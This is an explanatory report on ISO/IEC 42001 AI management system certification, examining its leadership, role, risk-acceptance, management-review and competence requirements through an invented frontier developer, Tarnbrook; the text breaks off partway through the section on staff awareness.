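# Leadership, competence and awareness in ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and what a certificate shows about a frontier AI developer

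## What ISO/IEC 42001 is and who certifies against it

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives, roles and processes by which an organisation directs how it develops, provides or uses AI. An organisation can apply the standard on its own or pay an independent auditing company to check its system and issue a certificate. ISO's *Shaping the future through standards* describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first global standard on AI management systems.

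Much of the standard concerns people. Top management must set an AI policy and assign responsibility, those whose work affects the organisation's AI must be competent, and everyone working under the organisation's control must know the policy. This is why there is interest in whether a certificate could reveal something about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much depends at these companies on what managers and engineers do when safety conflicts with a launch date.

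### A standard for organisations, not for models

The ISO/IEC (2021) drafting rules for committees define a management system as the interacting parts of an organisation that establish its policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them. A product standard for electric kettles, for example, sets limits on properties such as leakage current, and a laboratory tests whether a kettle meets them. Under ISO's rules, however, a management system standard may not contain specifications for products or services, test methods or performance levels.

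A model evaluation resembles the kettle test. Evaluators give an AI model a set of tasks, such as finding flaws in software or answering questions about pathogens, and score the results. An auditor working to ISO/IEC 42001 need not run the model. The auditor looks for evidence that the organisation has defined tests for its AI systems and criteria for using them, and that its staff carried out those tests. The organisation writes the criteria itself and, under clause 6.1.1, decides which risks are acceptable. Two developers could set very different limits, release models that differ greatly in how much harm they could do, and both conform.

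This is because ISO wants its standards to suit organisations of every size and sector, and some certificates state the limit explicitly. Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen, received a certificate in April 2026 that "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services" (Auditdata, 2026). Still, a management system that works governs whether anyone tests the next model, who sees a bad result and who has the authority to hold back a release, whereas a test result describes one model on one date.

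### Who wrote it, and its status in 2026

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a Geneva body whose members are national standards institutes, 172 by its own count. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets standards for electrical and electronic technology, and the two share a joint committee on information technology. That committee's subcommittee on artificial intelligence, SC 42, prepared ISO/IEC 42001, according to the foreword of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). The first edition came out on 18 December 2023, and ISO/IEC's catalogue lists it at 51 pages.

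National and regional bodies can adopt an ISO text as their own. The Bureau of Indian Standards did so in July 2024 with *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), which is identical to the original. The European standards organisation CEN approved the text without modification on 13 March 2026, as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. CEN's rules required the standards bodies of 34 countries, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, to make it a national standard by September 2026 and to withdraw any conflicting standard. Slovenia published its edition in May.

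The obligation applies to the standards bodies. Companies in those countries do not have to follow the standard unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. A certificate against the European edition is based on the same requirements as one against the 2023 edition.

### How the document is laid out

Clauses 1 to 3 cover the standard's scope, references and definitions. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements for the management system.

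| Clause | Subject | What the organisation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Context | Identify the issues that bear on its AI work, its own role (developer, provider, user), the interested parties, and the scope of the system |
| 5 | Leadership | Have top management show commitment, set an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6 | Planning | Set risk criteria, plan how to assess and treat AI risks and impacts on people and society, and set objectives |
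| 7 | Support | Provide resources, competent and aware staff, communication and documents |
| 8 | Operation | Carry out the assessments and risk treatment planned under clause 6 |
| 9 | Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself, and have top management review the system |
| 10 | Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes |

The standard has four annexes. Annex A lists 38 controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. They are in nine groups: AI policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control. Annex C lists objectives and sources of risk that an organisation might consider, and Annex D discusses use of the standard in different sectors.

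Annex A is a reference list of 38 controls, and a certified organisation need not have implemented all of them. Clause 6.1.3 sets out how an organisation uses the list. The organisation assesses its AI risks, chooses how to treat them and works out which controls the treatment needs. It then compares those controls with Annex A to check that it has left out nothing necessary, and adds others where Annex A falls short. It records the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, which also gives reasons for including or excluding controls. Designated managers approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

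A firm that only uses a bought-in chatbot might exclude the controls on acquiring and preparing data because it trains no models. A model developer could hardly give that reason. Two organisations certified to the same standard can therefore operate different sets of controls, so the statement of applicability matters to anyone relying on a certificate. Auditdata's certificate refers to version 02 of its statement, dated 12 March 2026.

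### "Shall", "should" and notes

The committee drafted ISO/IEC 42001 under Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the editorial rules common to ISO and IEC standards. Under those rules, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A note may explain or illustrate, but it may not add a requirement. An auditor can therefore record a nonconformity, the formal finding of failure, only when the organisation has not met a requirement.

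Clause 5.2 requires the AI policy to "be communicated within the organization". If staff have never received the policy, the auditor should record a nonconformity.

Annex B, for example, uses "should" in its guidance on how staff report concerns about AI. The reporting mechanism should offer confidentiality, anonymity or both, and should protect people from reprisals. An organisation that provides neither has departed from a recommendation.

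The most important note for judging leadership, under clause 5.1, states that establishing, encouraging and modelling a responsible culture around AI "can be an important demonstration of commitment and leadership by top management". An auditor may treat such behaviour as evidence of commitment, but cannot use the note to fail a company that lacks it. In the Bureau of Indian Standards' reproduction of the text, the word "culture" appears in notes and guidance, but not in any "shall" sentence of clauses 4 to 10 or in any Annex A control.

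The controls in Annex A also use "shall", but they become binding once the organisation has determined that it needs them, because clause 8.1 requires it to implement the controls it has chosen. Control A.3.3, for example, requires a process for reporting concerns about the organisation's role with respect to an AI system. Once the organisation has determined that it needs this control, not having the process is a nonconformity.

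Section B.3.3 contains the features that might persuade a worried employee to use the reporting process, namely anonymity, protection from reprisals, and qualified staff with powers to investigate. Annex B is labelled "normative", which ordinarily means binding, but it consists of guidance. Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to consider that guidance, though under the opening of Annex B it does not have to justify in its statement of applicability which parts it follows. A company could therefore satisfy the control itself with a reporting channel that few of its staff trust.

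### Text shared with quality and environmental standards

Most of the wording on leadership, competence and awareness in ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the harmonised structure ISO uses for its management system standards, and has little to do with AI. Standards built on this structure share clause numbers, titles, core text and basic definitions. Leadership is clause 5, competence is clause 7.2 and awareness is clause 7.3 in ISO/IEC 42001, as in ISO 9001 (quality management) and ISO 14001 (environmental management). The shared structure lets an organisation run one combined management system and lets auditors cover several standards in one visit.

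A committee writing a new standard starts from the common text and adds its own bullet points, paragraphs or notes. Under ISO/IEC rules, these additions may not contradict or undermine the common text, and the committee must justify any deviation from it. During drafting, the committee sets the common text in blue and its own additions in black.

The AI committee wrote little of clauses 5.1, 7.2 and 7.3 in ISO/IEC 42001. The eight duties of top management, the three steps for securing competence and the three things that staff must know all come from the common core that ISO management system standards share, with "AI" where ISO 14001 has "environmental". ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 add some duties to that core. In clause 5.1, the AI committee's main addition was the note on culture.

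ISO/IEC 42001 shares even its wording on climate change with other ISO management system standards. Clause 4.1 requires an organisation seeking certification for its AI management to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue for it. ISO decided to add climate wording to its management system standards generally, and IAF/ISO (2024) explained the change in a joint communiqué covering both existing and new standards.

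ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 contain nearly the same leadership, competence and awareness requirements as ISO/IEC 42001, and organisations have been certified against them for decades. Research on how those certificates have performed is therefore relevant to ISO/IEC 42001. The comparison has limits, since a late delivery or a chemical spill is easier to observe than a badly judged decision to release a model.

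The older standards are also changing. *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard for a new era* (Wright, 2026) reported that a new edition of ISO 9001 arrived in September 2026. In *ISO 9001:2026 veröffentlicht* (2026), the German certification company DQS says the new edition focuses on quality culture, ethical behaviour and the responsibility of leaders. ISO/IEC 42001 keeps its 2023 wording, which mentions culture in a note.

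### Who certifies, and who pays

ISO writes standards but does not audit organisations or issue certificates. Certification bodies do that, and they compete for clients. Most are private companies, such as DQS or the British firm BSI.

Accreditation bodies supervise certification bodies. Many countries have a single national accreditation body, which checks that a certification body is competent and impartial for a particular standard. Accreditation does not carry over to another standard, or even to a new edition of the same one. For example, DQS (2026) had to obtain accreditation for the revised ISO 14001, which it received on 25 August 2026. For AI management systems, accreditation bodies can apply ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which supplements the general rules for certification bodies. An Indian accreditation body's version, NABCB's *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006*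 (2026), includes a ban on certification bodies selling AI management consulting to clients they certify.

Some places still have few accredited certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001. JAS-ANZ, the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand, had accredited four by September 2026, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026), which reported an Australian firm's accreditation.

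Accreditation bodies in different countries recognise one another's work through an international arrangement, so that a certificate issued in one country can be accepted in another. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which ran the arrangement, ceased operations on 1 January 2026. Its successor is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI).

The client chooses a certification body and pays it for the audits. The certification body pays the accreditation body for assessment and supervision. ISO, the IEC and their national members earn money from sales of the standard and from membership fees. Customers, regulators and members of the public who rely on the certificate generally pay none of these parties and have no say in who does the audit.

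A firm can also sell certificates without being accredited. IAF (2024) warned that unaccredited audits look like accredited ones on the surface. It also estimated that its certificate database was detecting 20,000 fakes a year.

ISO's yearly survey counts only accredited certificates. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), which summarises the latest edition, reports 1,611,729 valid certificates for ISO 9001 and 739,390 for ISO 14001 on 31 December 2025. ISO (2017) reported 1,106,356 for ISO 9001 at the end of 2016. The 2025 survey is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001. It counted a little over 3.28 million certificates across all standards, of which about 2.95 million were for ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and the workplace-safety standard ISO 45001. The remaining 330,000 or so cover every other standard in the survey, so the number for ISO/IEC 42001 must be below that.

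### Risk culture, and why outsiders want evidence of it

Risk culture is the shared beliefs and habits that determine how people notice, raise and act on risk, including under commercial pressure. When an engineer finds an alarming result a week before a launch, the culture shows in whether the engineer mentions it, whether a manager passes it on, and whether someone with the power to delay the launch does so. A company can have a written policy that requires all three steps even if its staff have learned not to take them.

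Frontier developers make many such decisions in private, and they compete in a market that rewards early release. Regulators, customers and the public see mainly what the companies choose to publish. Model evaluations fill only part of this gap, because they measure the model and not how people will act on the results. A developer with a poor culture might run good tests and then explain away the bad results.

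A certificate is attractive in this position because an outside auditor, with access to staff and internal records, has examined how the company handles leadership, competence and awareness. The standard's introduction says that a conforming organisation "can generate evidence of its responsibility and accountability" regarding its role in AI. Some large technology companies already hold certificates, including AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for four of its AI services. Whether the evidence covers a company's culture depends on what the leadership clause requires top management to do and what an auditor will accept as proof.

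## What top management must do, and what counts as evidence

Four clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 explicitly require top management to show commitment to the AI management system (clause 5.1), establish the AI policy (5.2), assign roles (5.3) and review how well the system works (9.3). Clause 6.1.3 also requires a decision about risk, which a more junior manager may take. Few of these clauses require a particular record, so an auditor assessing leadership has to judge how much each piece of evidence proves.

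### Who counts as top management

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines top management as the person or group who directs and controls an organisation at the highest level. One note adds that top management has the power to delegate authority and provide resources. Another note, which matters more for large companies, says that if the management system covers only part of an organisation, top management means the people who run that part.

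Tarnbrook, an invented company, has 3,000 staff and trains general-purpose AI models. It wants a certificate for its product group, 150 people who turn the models into an office assistant that business customers connect to their email and files. The scope excludes the research division, which trains and tests the models, as well as the chief executive and the board. For this certificate, Tarnbrook's top management is the head of product and two deputies, who run engineering and operations. Clause 5.1 applies to them but not to the chief executive, who sets the company's launch calendar.

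An auditor could question this arrangement. When other organisations run important functions, ISO's draft *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2025) advises paying particular attention to where the organisation takes its most important decisions and who its top management is. Tarnbrook's product group is in a similar position, because the research division supplies its models. If the head of product needs the chief executive's consent to hire a tester or move a launch, the head of product probably does not control the group at the highest level. Tarnbrook could settle the matter by counting the chief executive as top management for this system.

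The standard also defines a governing body as the people accountable for the organisation's performance and conformance, such as a board of directors. No requirement uses the term, and outside the definitions it appears only in Annex B, where section B.2.3 recommends that the governing body's policies inform the AI policy. Tarnbrook could therefore conform even if the whole company were in scope and its board went years without discussing AI risk.

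The committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 could have added requirements for those who govern an organization separately from its top management. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use*, a 2023 draft of the common text for management system standards, advises writers to add such requirements to clause 5.1 when someone other than top management provides governance. It mentions the anti-bribery standard, ISO 37001, as one whose writers needed to separate the two roles. The AI committee defined the governance role but gave it no duties. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a guide called *What are the ISO 42001 requirements*, which treats the board's involvement as a benefit but management's as necessary throughout the three-year certification cycle.

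### The eight duties in clause 5.1

Top management must demonstrate leadership and commitment by doing eight things. Four begin with "ensuring", and ISO explains that top management may delegate this work but remains responsible for making sure that someone does it. The other four use verbs such as "communicating" and "promoting", and an auditor can expect to see executives do these themselves.

Clause 5.1 does not ask for any document. The table gives examples of what an auditor might find at Tarnbrook.

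| Duty | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure that the AI policy and objectives exist and are compatible with the organisation's strategy | Planning papers in which an AI objective changed a product plan | A policy and a strategy that never refer to each other | The group has no AI objectives, or its product plan contradicts them |
| Ensure that the system's requirements are part of business processes | The release tool that engineers use every week asks for the risk assessment | One person keeps a separate compliance folder | Teams release features without the assessment that their own procedure requires |
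| Ensure that resources are available | A request for two testers, the decision on it and the hiring record | An executive's assurance that money is available | Planned tests lapse because posts stay empty |
| Communicate the importance of AI management and of conforming | A message about a real incident, which staff remember | A yearly email to all staff | Nobody can recall or produce any message |
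| Ensure that the system achieves its intended results | A missed target, followed by a decision | A dashboard that management never discusses | The group misses the same target every quarter and nobody responds |
| Direct and support people who contribute to the system | Engineers describe a manager who freed a week for risk work | Job descriptions that mention responsible AI | Managers tell staff to skip risk work to meet a deadline |
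| Promote continual improvement | Proposals from staff, with management's answers | A slogan on the intranet | The same fault returns and no executive asks why |
| Support other managers in leading their own areas | A deputy describes an unpopular decision that the head of product backed | An organisation chart | The head of product routinely overrules managers on matters assigned to them |

ISO advises auditors to look at the policies, objectives, resources and messages that management has produced, to interview staff about how engaged their executives are, and to confirm in interviews that executives understand the subject the system covers. The final edition, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), came out in May, and the main changes listed in its foreword concern remote auditing. BSI, a certification body, adds the minutes of management meetings in its *Implementation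 Checklist* for the 2015 editions of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, and asks whether staff see their leaders taking part in key decisions.

A record is more convincing if Tarnbrook made it for its own use, before anyone had planned the audit, and if it shows management giving something up. For example, an email from March that moves two engineers from a new feature to testing is better evidence than a speech about responsible AI, because the head of product had to give up engineering time on the feature. If the head of product and the two engineers independently give the same account of that decision, the auditor has better evidence than either interview alone would provide.

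The standard sets no minimum for staff or money, and clause 7.1 leaves the organisation to determine what it needs, so an audit of resources depends heavily on what the organisation has written down. If Tarnbrook's test plan calls for four testers and the group has employed two for nine months, the auditor can hold the company to its own figure. If the plan had called for only two, there would be no gap to report, even if two were far too few. An auditor with technical knowledge might doubt the figure but would have a harder case to make.

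Top management must ensure that the AI policy and objectives are compatible with the organisation's strategic direction. The clause does not require the strategy itself to be cautious, so a company that intends to be first to market with every new capability can write a policy compatible with that goal.

Clause 5 mentions culture only in the second note to 5.1, and an auditor cannot base a nonconformity on that note. Suppose several engineers tell the auditor that the head of product ridicules anyone who suggests delaying a launch. None of the eight duties mentions such behaviour. The auditor could treat it as a failure to direct and support people who contribute to the system, but the finding would be well supported only if the auditor also found an effect, such as risk assessments that engineers left unfinished. If the paperwork were complete, Tarnbrook could reasonably contest the finding.

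ISO accepts that some clauses are hard to check against a written procedure. For those clauses, it asks auditors to judge whether the organisation has met the intent. Two competent auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same executives. A failure of leadership is easier to prove under another clause, for instance by showing that a management review never took place.

### The AI policy

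Clause 5.2 requires top management to establish an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose and provides a framework for setting AI objectives. The policy must also include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to improve the management system continually. The organisation must document the policy, refer in it to other policies where relevant, communicate it internally, and make it available to interested parties "as appropriate".

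The clause does not require a commitment to safety or any limit on what the organisation will release. Annex B goes further, but it is only guidance. Under section B.2.2, the policy should reflect the organisation's values, its culture and the amount of risk it is willing to take, and should include principles for all its AI work. It should also set out how the organisation handles exceptions to the policy. This would be especially useful at a frontier developer, because a company under pressure to launch may keep its policy and grant itself an exception.

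An auditor can check that the policy has the required content by reading it. To find out whether it has any effect, the auditor has to trace one of its commitments through the group's work. Suppose Tarnbrook's policy commits the product group to keeping customers in control of what the assistant does. Strong evidence would be an objective that the assistant ask before deleting or sending anything, with test results for each version and an example of a poor result that led to a change. A policy that would suit a bank or a hospital equally well, with objectives written separately from it, is weak evidence, even if it contains everything that clause 5.2 lists.

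It is a clear failure if the policy lacks a required commitment, or if the compliance team wrote and published it without top management establishing it. BSI describes a signature from senior management as best practice but notes that it is not required, so a missing signature is not a failure in itself. Minutes showing the three executives discussing and changing a draft would be better evidence than their signatures.

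### Roles and the authority that goes with them

Clause 5.3 requires top management to ensure that the organisation assigns and communicates responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles. Top management must itself assign the responsibility and authority for ensuring that the management system conforms to the standard, and for reporting to top management on how the system performs. One person may do both jobs and also run a product.

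Control A.3.2 covers AI roles more broadly, requiring the organisation to define and allocate them "according to the needs of the organization". It applies to a company that has determined it needs the control. The guidance in B.3.2 gives examples of areas that may need an owner, including risk management, impact assessment, security, safety, privacy, human oversight and relations with suppliers. Neither clause 5.3 nor the control requires a written table of roles, but a group of 150 people would find it hard to show without one that everybody knows who decides what.

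Here is part of Tarnbrook's role table in a weak and a strong version.

| Task | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure that the system conforms to the standard | AI governance committee | Operations deputy. May order any team in the group to correct a failure by a set date |
| Report to top management on the system's performance | (blank) | AI risk lead. Reports monthly and can open all test and incident records |
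| Assess risks | Product managers | The product manager for each feature writes the assessment. The AI risk lead may reject it |
| Check models from the research division | Research | Engineering deputy. May refuse a model that arrives without a full test report |
| Oversee the assistant in use | Everyone | Support lead. May switch off a feature at any hour without asking |
| Accept the remaining risk | Management | Head of product for high risks, engineering deputy for the rest. Neither may pass this on |
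| Decide on release | Head of product | Head of product, once the AI risk lead has agreed. If the lead refuses, the chief executive decides |

The blank cell in the weak version is a nonconformity unless Tarnbrook can show that top management gave someone the task in another way. Most of the other weak entries are harder to fault. Clause 5.3 does not forbid giving a responsibility to a committee, though each member can assume that another is acting. The entry "Research" refers to a division over which the head of product has no authority, so nobody in the group has to check the models the group receives.

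The weak version of the table also lists tasks without powers, although the clause requires authorities as well as responsibilities. An auditor can test for this by asking a product manager and the AI risk lead separately who may reject a risk assessment. If they name different people, the table has not made that authority clear. The risk lead can provide stronger evidence by producing an assessment they rejected and the corrected version. BSI suggests asking senior managers how they stay informed about what the management system needs. Executives who rely on the risk lead's monthly report should be able to describe the latest one.

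The last row of the table goes beyond ISO/IEC 42001, since an entry of "Head of product" alone would conform. But ISO, in its advice to standard writers, counts an organisation's failure to meet a requirement it has included in its own management system as a nonconformity. If Tarnbrook adopts the strong table and the head of product then launches over the risk lead's refusal without going to the chief executive, the auditor can record a nonconformity. The auditor could not do so at a competitor without that rule. A cautious company therefore has a reason to promise less in its procedures than it intends to do.

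Even the strong version has a weakness, because the AI risk lead reports to the head of product, who decides the lead's pay and promotion. Tarnbrook could have the lead report to someone outside the product group, but neither clause 5.3 nor control A.3.2 requires this.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Some risk usually remains after an organisation has applied its controls. Clause 6.1.3 requires the organisation to obtain approval from "the designated management" for its risk treatment plan and for accepting this residual risk. The clause does not name top management. The organisation decides which managers to designate, and may choose one whose bonus depends on launching the AI system.

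The clause also does not require that manager to be more senior when the risk is larger. Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself, so the accepted risk may fall largely on outsiders, who have no part in the approval. The organisation has to make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate", which leaves it wide discretion over what to disclose.

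A weak record of acceptance at Tarnbrook would be a line at the foot of the risk register, "Management accepts all residual risks", with a date in the week before the audit. It does not show that anyone considered a particular risk. A strong one might read as follows:

> On 3 August 2026, the engineering deputy accepted the risk that the assistant deletes a customer's files by mistake. The deputy accepted a medium level of risk after controls because customers can restore files for 30 days and, in tests, the assistant deleted the wrong file in 2 of 5,000 tasks. This acceptance ends on 3 February 2027, or earlier if the research division supplies a new model.

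The strong record lets an auditor check the test result, compare the risk level with Tarnbrook's risk criteria and see whether anyone reconsidered the acceptance when a new model arrived. The standard does not require an expiry date for the acceptance, but clause 8.2 requires a new risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. An acceptance should not remain in force after the assessment it relied on has been replaced.

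The clearest failure is to have no approval, or approval from someone the organisation never designated. Timing is less clear, because clause 6.1.3 sets no deadline. If Tarnbrook obtained approval three weeks after a launch, customers would have been exposed to the risk for three weeks before any manager accepted it, and an auditor would still have good grounds for a nonconformity.

The case is harder when the remaining risk exceeds the organisation's own limit. Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria that distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks, but clause 6.1.3 does not explicitly prohibit management from accepting an unacceptable one. An auditor could argue that criteria do not distinguish anything if management can ignore them. The argument is much stronger if Tarnbrook's procedure forbids anyone to accept a risk above the limit, because the auditor can then point to a broken rule.

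### Management review

Clause 9.3 requires top management to review the management system at planned intervals, which the organisation sets. The wording is "top management shall review", without the word "ensuring", which would allow them to delegate the review. A report that the compliance manager writes and three executives approve by email is therefore poor evidence that the executives reviewed the system.

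The review must cover earlier actions, changes in external and internal issues, and changes in what interested parties need and expect. It must also cover opportunities for improvement and the system's performance, including trends in nonconformities and corrective actions, monitoring results and audit results. The results must include decisions on those opportunities and on any need to change the system, and the organisation must keep documents as evidence of the results.

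The list does not include the results of risk assessments or impact assessments, or concerns that staff have raised. The assessment results may still reach the review as monitoring results, or because top management asks for them, but an agenda that follows clause 9.3.2 line by line can leave them out. An executive at a conforming company could attend every review without hearing that the latest model had produced alarming test results, if the company had not chosen to monitor those results.

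The next table shows two possible records of the same meeting at Tarnbrook, on 12 October 2026.

| Item | Weak record | Strong record |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Product leadership team | Head of product, both deputies and the AI risk lead, for the full two hours |
| Earlier actions | All on track | Four of five complete. Hiring a second tester is seven weeks late. The head of product approved a contractor, who starts by 2 November |
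| Changes | None of note | In November the research division will supply a model that can act without asking the user. The current risk assessment assumes that users approve each action |
| Interested parties | (blank) | Two hospital customers want 30 days' notice of any change of model |
| Performance | All indicators green | Nonconformities rose from three to seven in two quarters. In five of the seven, teams released updates before finishing the tests. Internal audit found the same problem |
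| Improvement | Continue to raise awareness | Engineering proposes that the release tool block any update without a finished test report |
| Decisions | The system remains suitable, adequate and effective | Engineering will build the block by 30 November. The head of product moved the launch from 1 December to 19 January so that the AI risk lead can check a new assessment. Sales accepts that it will miss its year-end target |

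An auditor can find two failures in the weak record just by reading it. It contains nothing on interested parties, and "all indicators green" describes one moment, although the clause calls for trends. The auditor needs other documents to test the rest. ISO suggests considering whether information is complete, correct, consistent and current. The auditor could compare "all on track" with the list of actions, which shows the late hire, and "none of note" with the research division's delivery schedule. "The system remains suitable, adequate and effective" repeats words from clause 9.3.1 and, without any reasoning, is little evidence of a review.

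BSI asks whether managers receive enough data to make sound decisions in the review. The strong record passes that test because its figures could have led the executives to a different conclusion. It also shows that they gave up a launch date, which an auditor would rightly take as evidence of commitment under clause 5.1.

Tarnbrook could have conformed without that delay. If the same executives had read the same figures, approved the block in the release tool and kept the launch on 1 December, the record would still have contained every required input and a decision on improvement, so it would have met clause 9.3. Tarnbrook would still have had to perform a new risk assessment under clause 8.2, because the new model is a significant change, and a designated manager would have had to accept the remaining risk. The head of product could have done so on 30 November, the day before launch.

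### Authority to stop a release

No clause in ISO/IEC 42001 gives any person the authority to stop a release. Control A.6.2.5 comes closest. An organisation that needs this control must document a deployment plan and ensure that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". The guidance in B.6.2.5 recommends release criteria, which can include tests, performance measures and management approvals. If Tarnbrook adopts the control, sets a limit and releases a model that exceeds it, the auditor has a nonconformity to record.

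The organisation chooses the requirements, however, and may revise them. If a system cannot meet its criteria, section B.6.2.4 advises the organisation to reconsider or manage shortcomings in the intended use and the performance requirements, among other things. This is sometimes sensible, such as when a company withdraws a feature that failed its test and releases the others. But the advice also allows a company to relax a limit after seeing the result. An auditor might find the change in the document history and ask for the reason, but no requirement prohibits the change.

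The standard does not require the people who assess risk to be independent of those who run the product. Clause 9.2.2 does require the organisation to select internal auditors and conduct audits in a way that ensures objectivity and impartiality. Tarnbrook's internal auditor must therefore be impartial when checking whether the risk assessment followed the procedure, but the product manager who wrote the assessment may be the person who most wants the feature released.

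Defenders of the standard can reply that a general standard should leave such choices to each organisation. It has to work for a dentist who uses AI to read X-rays as well as for a company that trains models. A dental practice with six staff could not set up an independent risk function and would gain little from one. This reasoning is explicit in the introduction to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, which refers to an "appropriate balance between governance mechanisms and innovation" and lets organisations match the level of control to the risk of each use. On this view, a frontier developer that assesses its risks honestly will recognise pressure to launch as one of them and decide that it needs someone with the power to block a launch. Clause 8.1 will then require it to put that control into practice.

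The reply is a good argument against a universal rule, but the committee could have required an independent check on release only from organisations that develop high-risk systems. ISO/IEC drafting rules allow a committee to add requirements for its own subject to the common text, and the rule against performance levels concerns products and services, not who holds authority. Clause 4.1 already requires each organisation to determine its role, and according to a note to that clause, the role can affect which requirements apply and how far.

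The reply also relies on the judgement of the people the control would restrain. At Tarnbrook, the head of product approves the risk treatment plan. A plan that gave the AI risk lead the power to hold a launch would take that power away from the head of product, who can reject the plan and sign off on the remaining risk as acceptable.

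## What staff must know and be able to do

At Tarnbrook, the invented company whose product group wants a certificate, the head of product approves releases based on other people's test results. If a tester overlooks a dangerous capability, the head of product may accept a much larger risk than the one on the form. Clause 7.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 covers whether people are competent to do such work, and clause 7.3 covers what everyone working for the organisation must know.

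The Bureau of Indian Standards edition defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". By this definition, a tester who can explain how to test a model but gets unreliable results is not competent, whatever their qualifications.

### Competence, step by step

The organisation first determines what competence it needs from people whose work affects its AI performance. "Performance" covers the results of the management system as well as the AI. Tarnbrook's list should therefore include the product managers who write risk assessments, the support lead who can switch off a feature, and the head of product, who accepts high risks. Clause 7.2 makes no exception for executives, so an auditor can ask what the head of product needs to understand about a model before signing.

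The standard does not specify which skills a job requires. If Tarnbrook decides that a tester needs only "a general understanding of AI", the auditor would have to use the consequences, such as faults that testers missed, to argue that this requirement is too low.

The organisation must then ensure that these people are competent "on the basis of appropriate education, training or experience". Because of the "or", a self-taught tester with a good record can qualify without a degree.

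If someone falls short, the organisation must act and then evaluate whether the action worked. A note to the clause lists training, mentoring, moving people to other work, and hiring or contracting someone who already has the skill as options. The clause leaves the evaluation method open, but an attendance list is not enough because it records only that the training took place.

Finally, the organisation must have "appropriate documented information" as evidence of competence. It does not strictly need a written list of required skills, but without one it would struggle to show that it had determined them.

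### A tester's row in the competence table

Many organisations record these steps in a table with a row for each role or person. Tarnbrook's second tester, a contractor who started on 2 November 2026, tests each new model from the research division for one dangerous capability, breaking into computer systems. The research division has already tested the model without access to email and files, but the product group gives it that access, which may allow it to do more.

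| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Required skill | Measure how well a model can break into a test network using the assistant's tools. Recognise when a model failed because of a fault in the test |
| Proof | Four years of testing company networks for security flaws, confirmed by two former clients. No experience with AI models |
| Gap | In a trial on 4 November, the contractor reported that an older model completed 5 of 20 break-in tasks. The research division had measured 14. The contractor had not noticed a time limit that cut the model off |
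| Action | Three weeks of work alongside the first tester, who repeats every test until the contractor passes the check |
| Check | On 2 December, the contractor tests a different model, without knowing its earlier score or that the first tester has planted two faults in the set-up. To pass, the contractor must find both faults and come within three tasks of the research division's figure |

The required skill has two parts because a low score can mean either that the model can't do the task or that the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or a broken tool. A tester who mistakes the second case for the first could write a reassuring report about a dangerous model. The check would expose this mistake, which a written exam on AI safety might miss.

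The check has only 20 tasks, so chance could easily move a score by two or three, and finding the planted faults is probably the better evidence of skill. The comparison also assumes that the research division measured the model correctly. If its testers underestimated the model, a contractor who makes the same mistake will pass. Passing also doesn't show that the contractor can test a model's knowledge of pathogens, a skill that needs its own row.

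Tarnbrook could have filled the same five columns with "understands AI safety", "online certificate", "none", "yearly webinar" and "attended". Clause 7.2 requires a company to act, and to evaluate what it did, only "where applicable". An auditor might object that nobody evaluated whether the webinar worked, but Tarnbrook could answer that it had found no gap and that the webinar was an extra. A company that never looks for gaps therefore has fewer actions to defend. The auditor's best response is to ask how Tarnbrook established that there was no gap.

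An auditor can also assess competence through other parts of the management system. IAF's *Revised ISO 9001 APG Paper on Auditing Competence* (2022) announced new guidance from a group of quality experts and auditors, who looked at competence across all the requirements of ISO 9001. In an AI audit, an auditor who found a poor test report would trace it back to the tester's competence record.

AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that an auditor assesses the management system and that the standard is not a scheme for certifying people. Even a thorough audit of clause 7.2 therefore does not certify the tester. A customer who sees Tarnbrook's certificate can infer that the company has a process for making sure its people are competent, but not that this contractor passed the check.

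### Recording who does the work

Control A.4.6 requires the organisation to document the people it uses, and their competences, across the life of an AI system, including development, verification, deployment, operation, maintenance and decommissioning.

The guidance in section B.4.6 recommends considering the need for diverse expertise. Its examples include data scientists, people who oversee AI systems, specialists in safety, security and privacy, and experts in the field where customers will use the system. It notes that different people may be needed at different stages of the system's life cycle.

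Clause 7.2 covers the competence an organisation needs and control A.4.6 covers the people it has, so an auditor can compare the two records. If Tarnbrook's risk assessment mentions attacks on hospital customers, but its staff record lists nobody who knows how hospitals use the assistant, the company probably has a gap that its competence table should show.

Under section B.4.2, an organisation that lacks the necessary resources, including people, should revise the system's design or its deployment requirements. If Tarnbrook could not find a second tester, it might remove the assistant's ability to run programs until it found one. But the wording also appears to allow the company to drop the break-in test from its deployment requirements.

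### Three things everyone must know

Clause 7.3 applies to more people than clause 7.2. Everyone who does work under the organisation's control must be aware of:

- the AI policy
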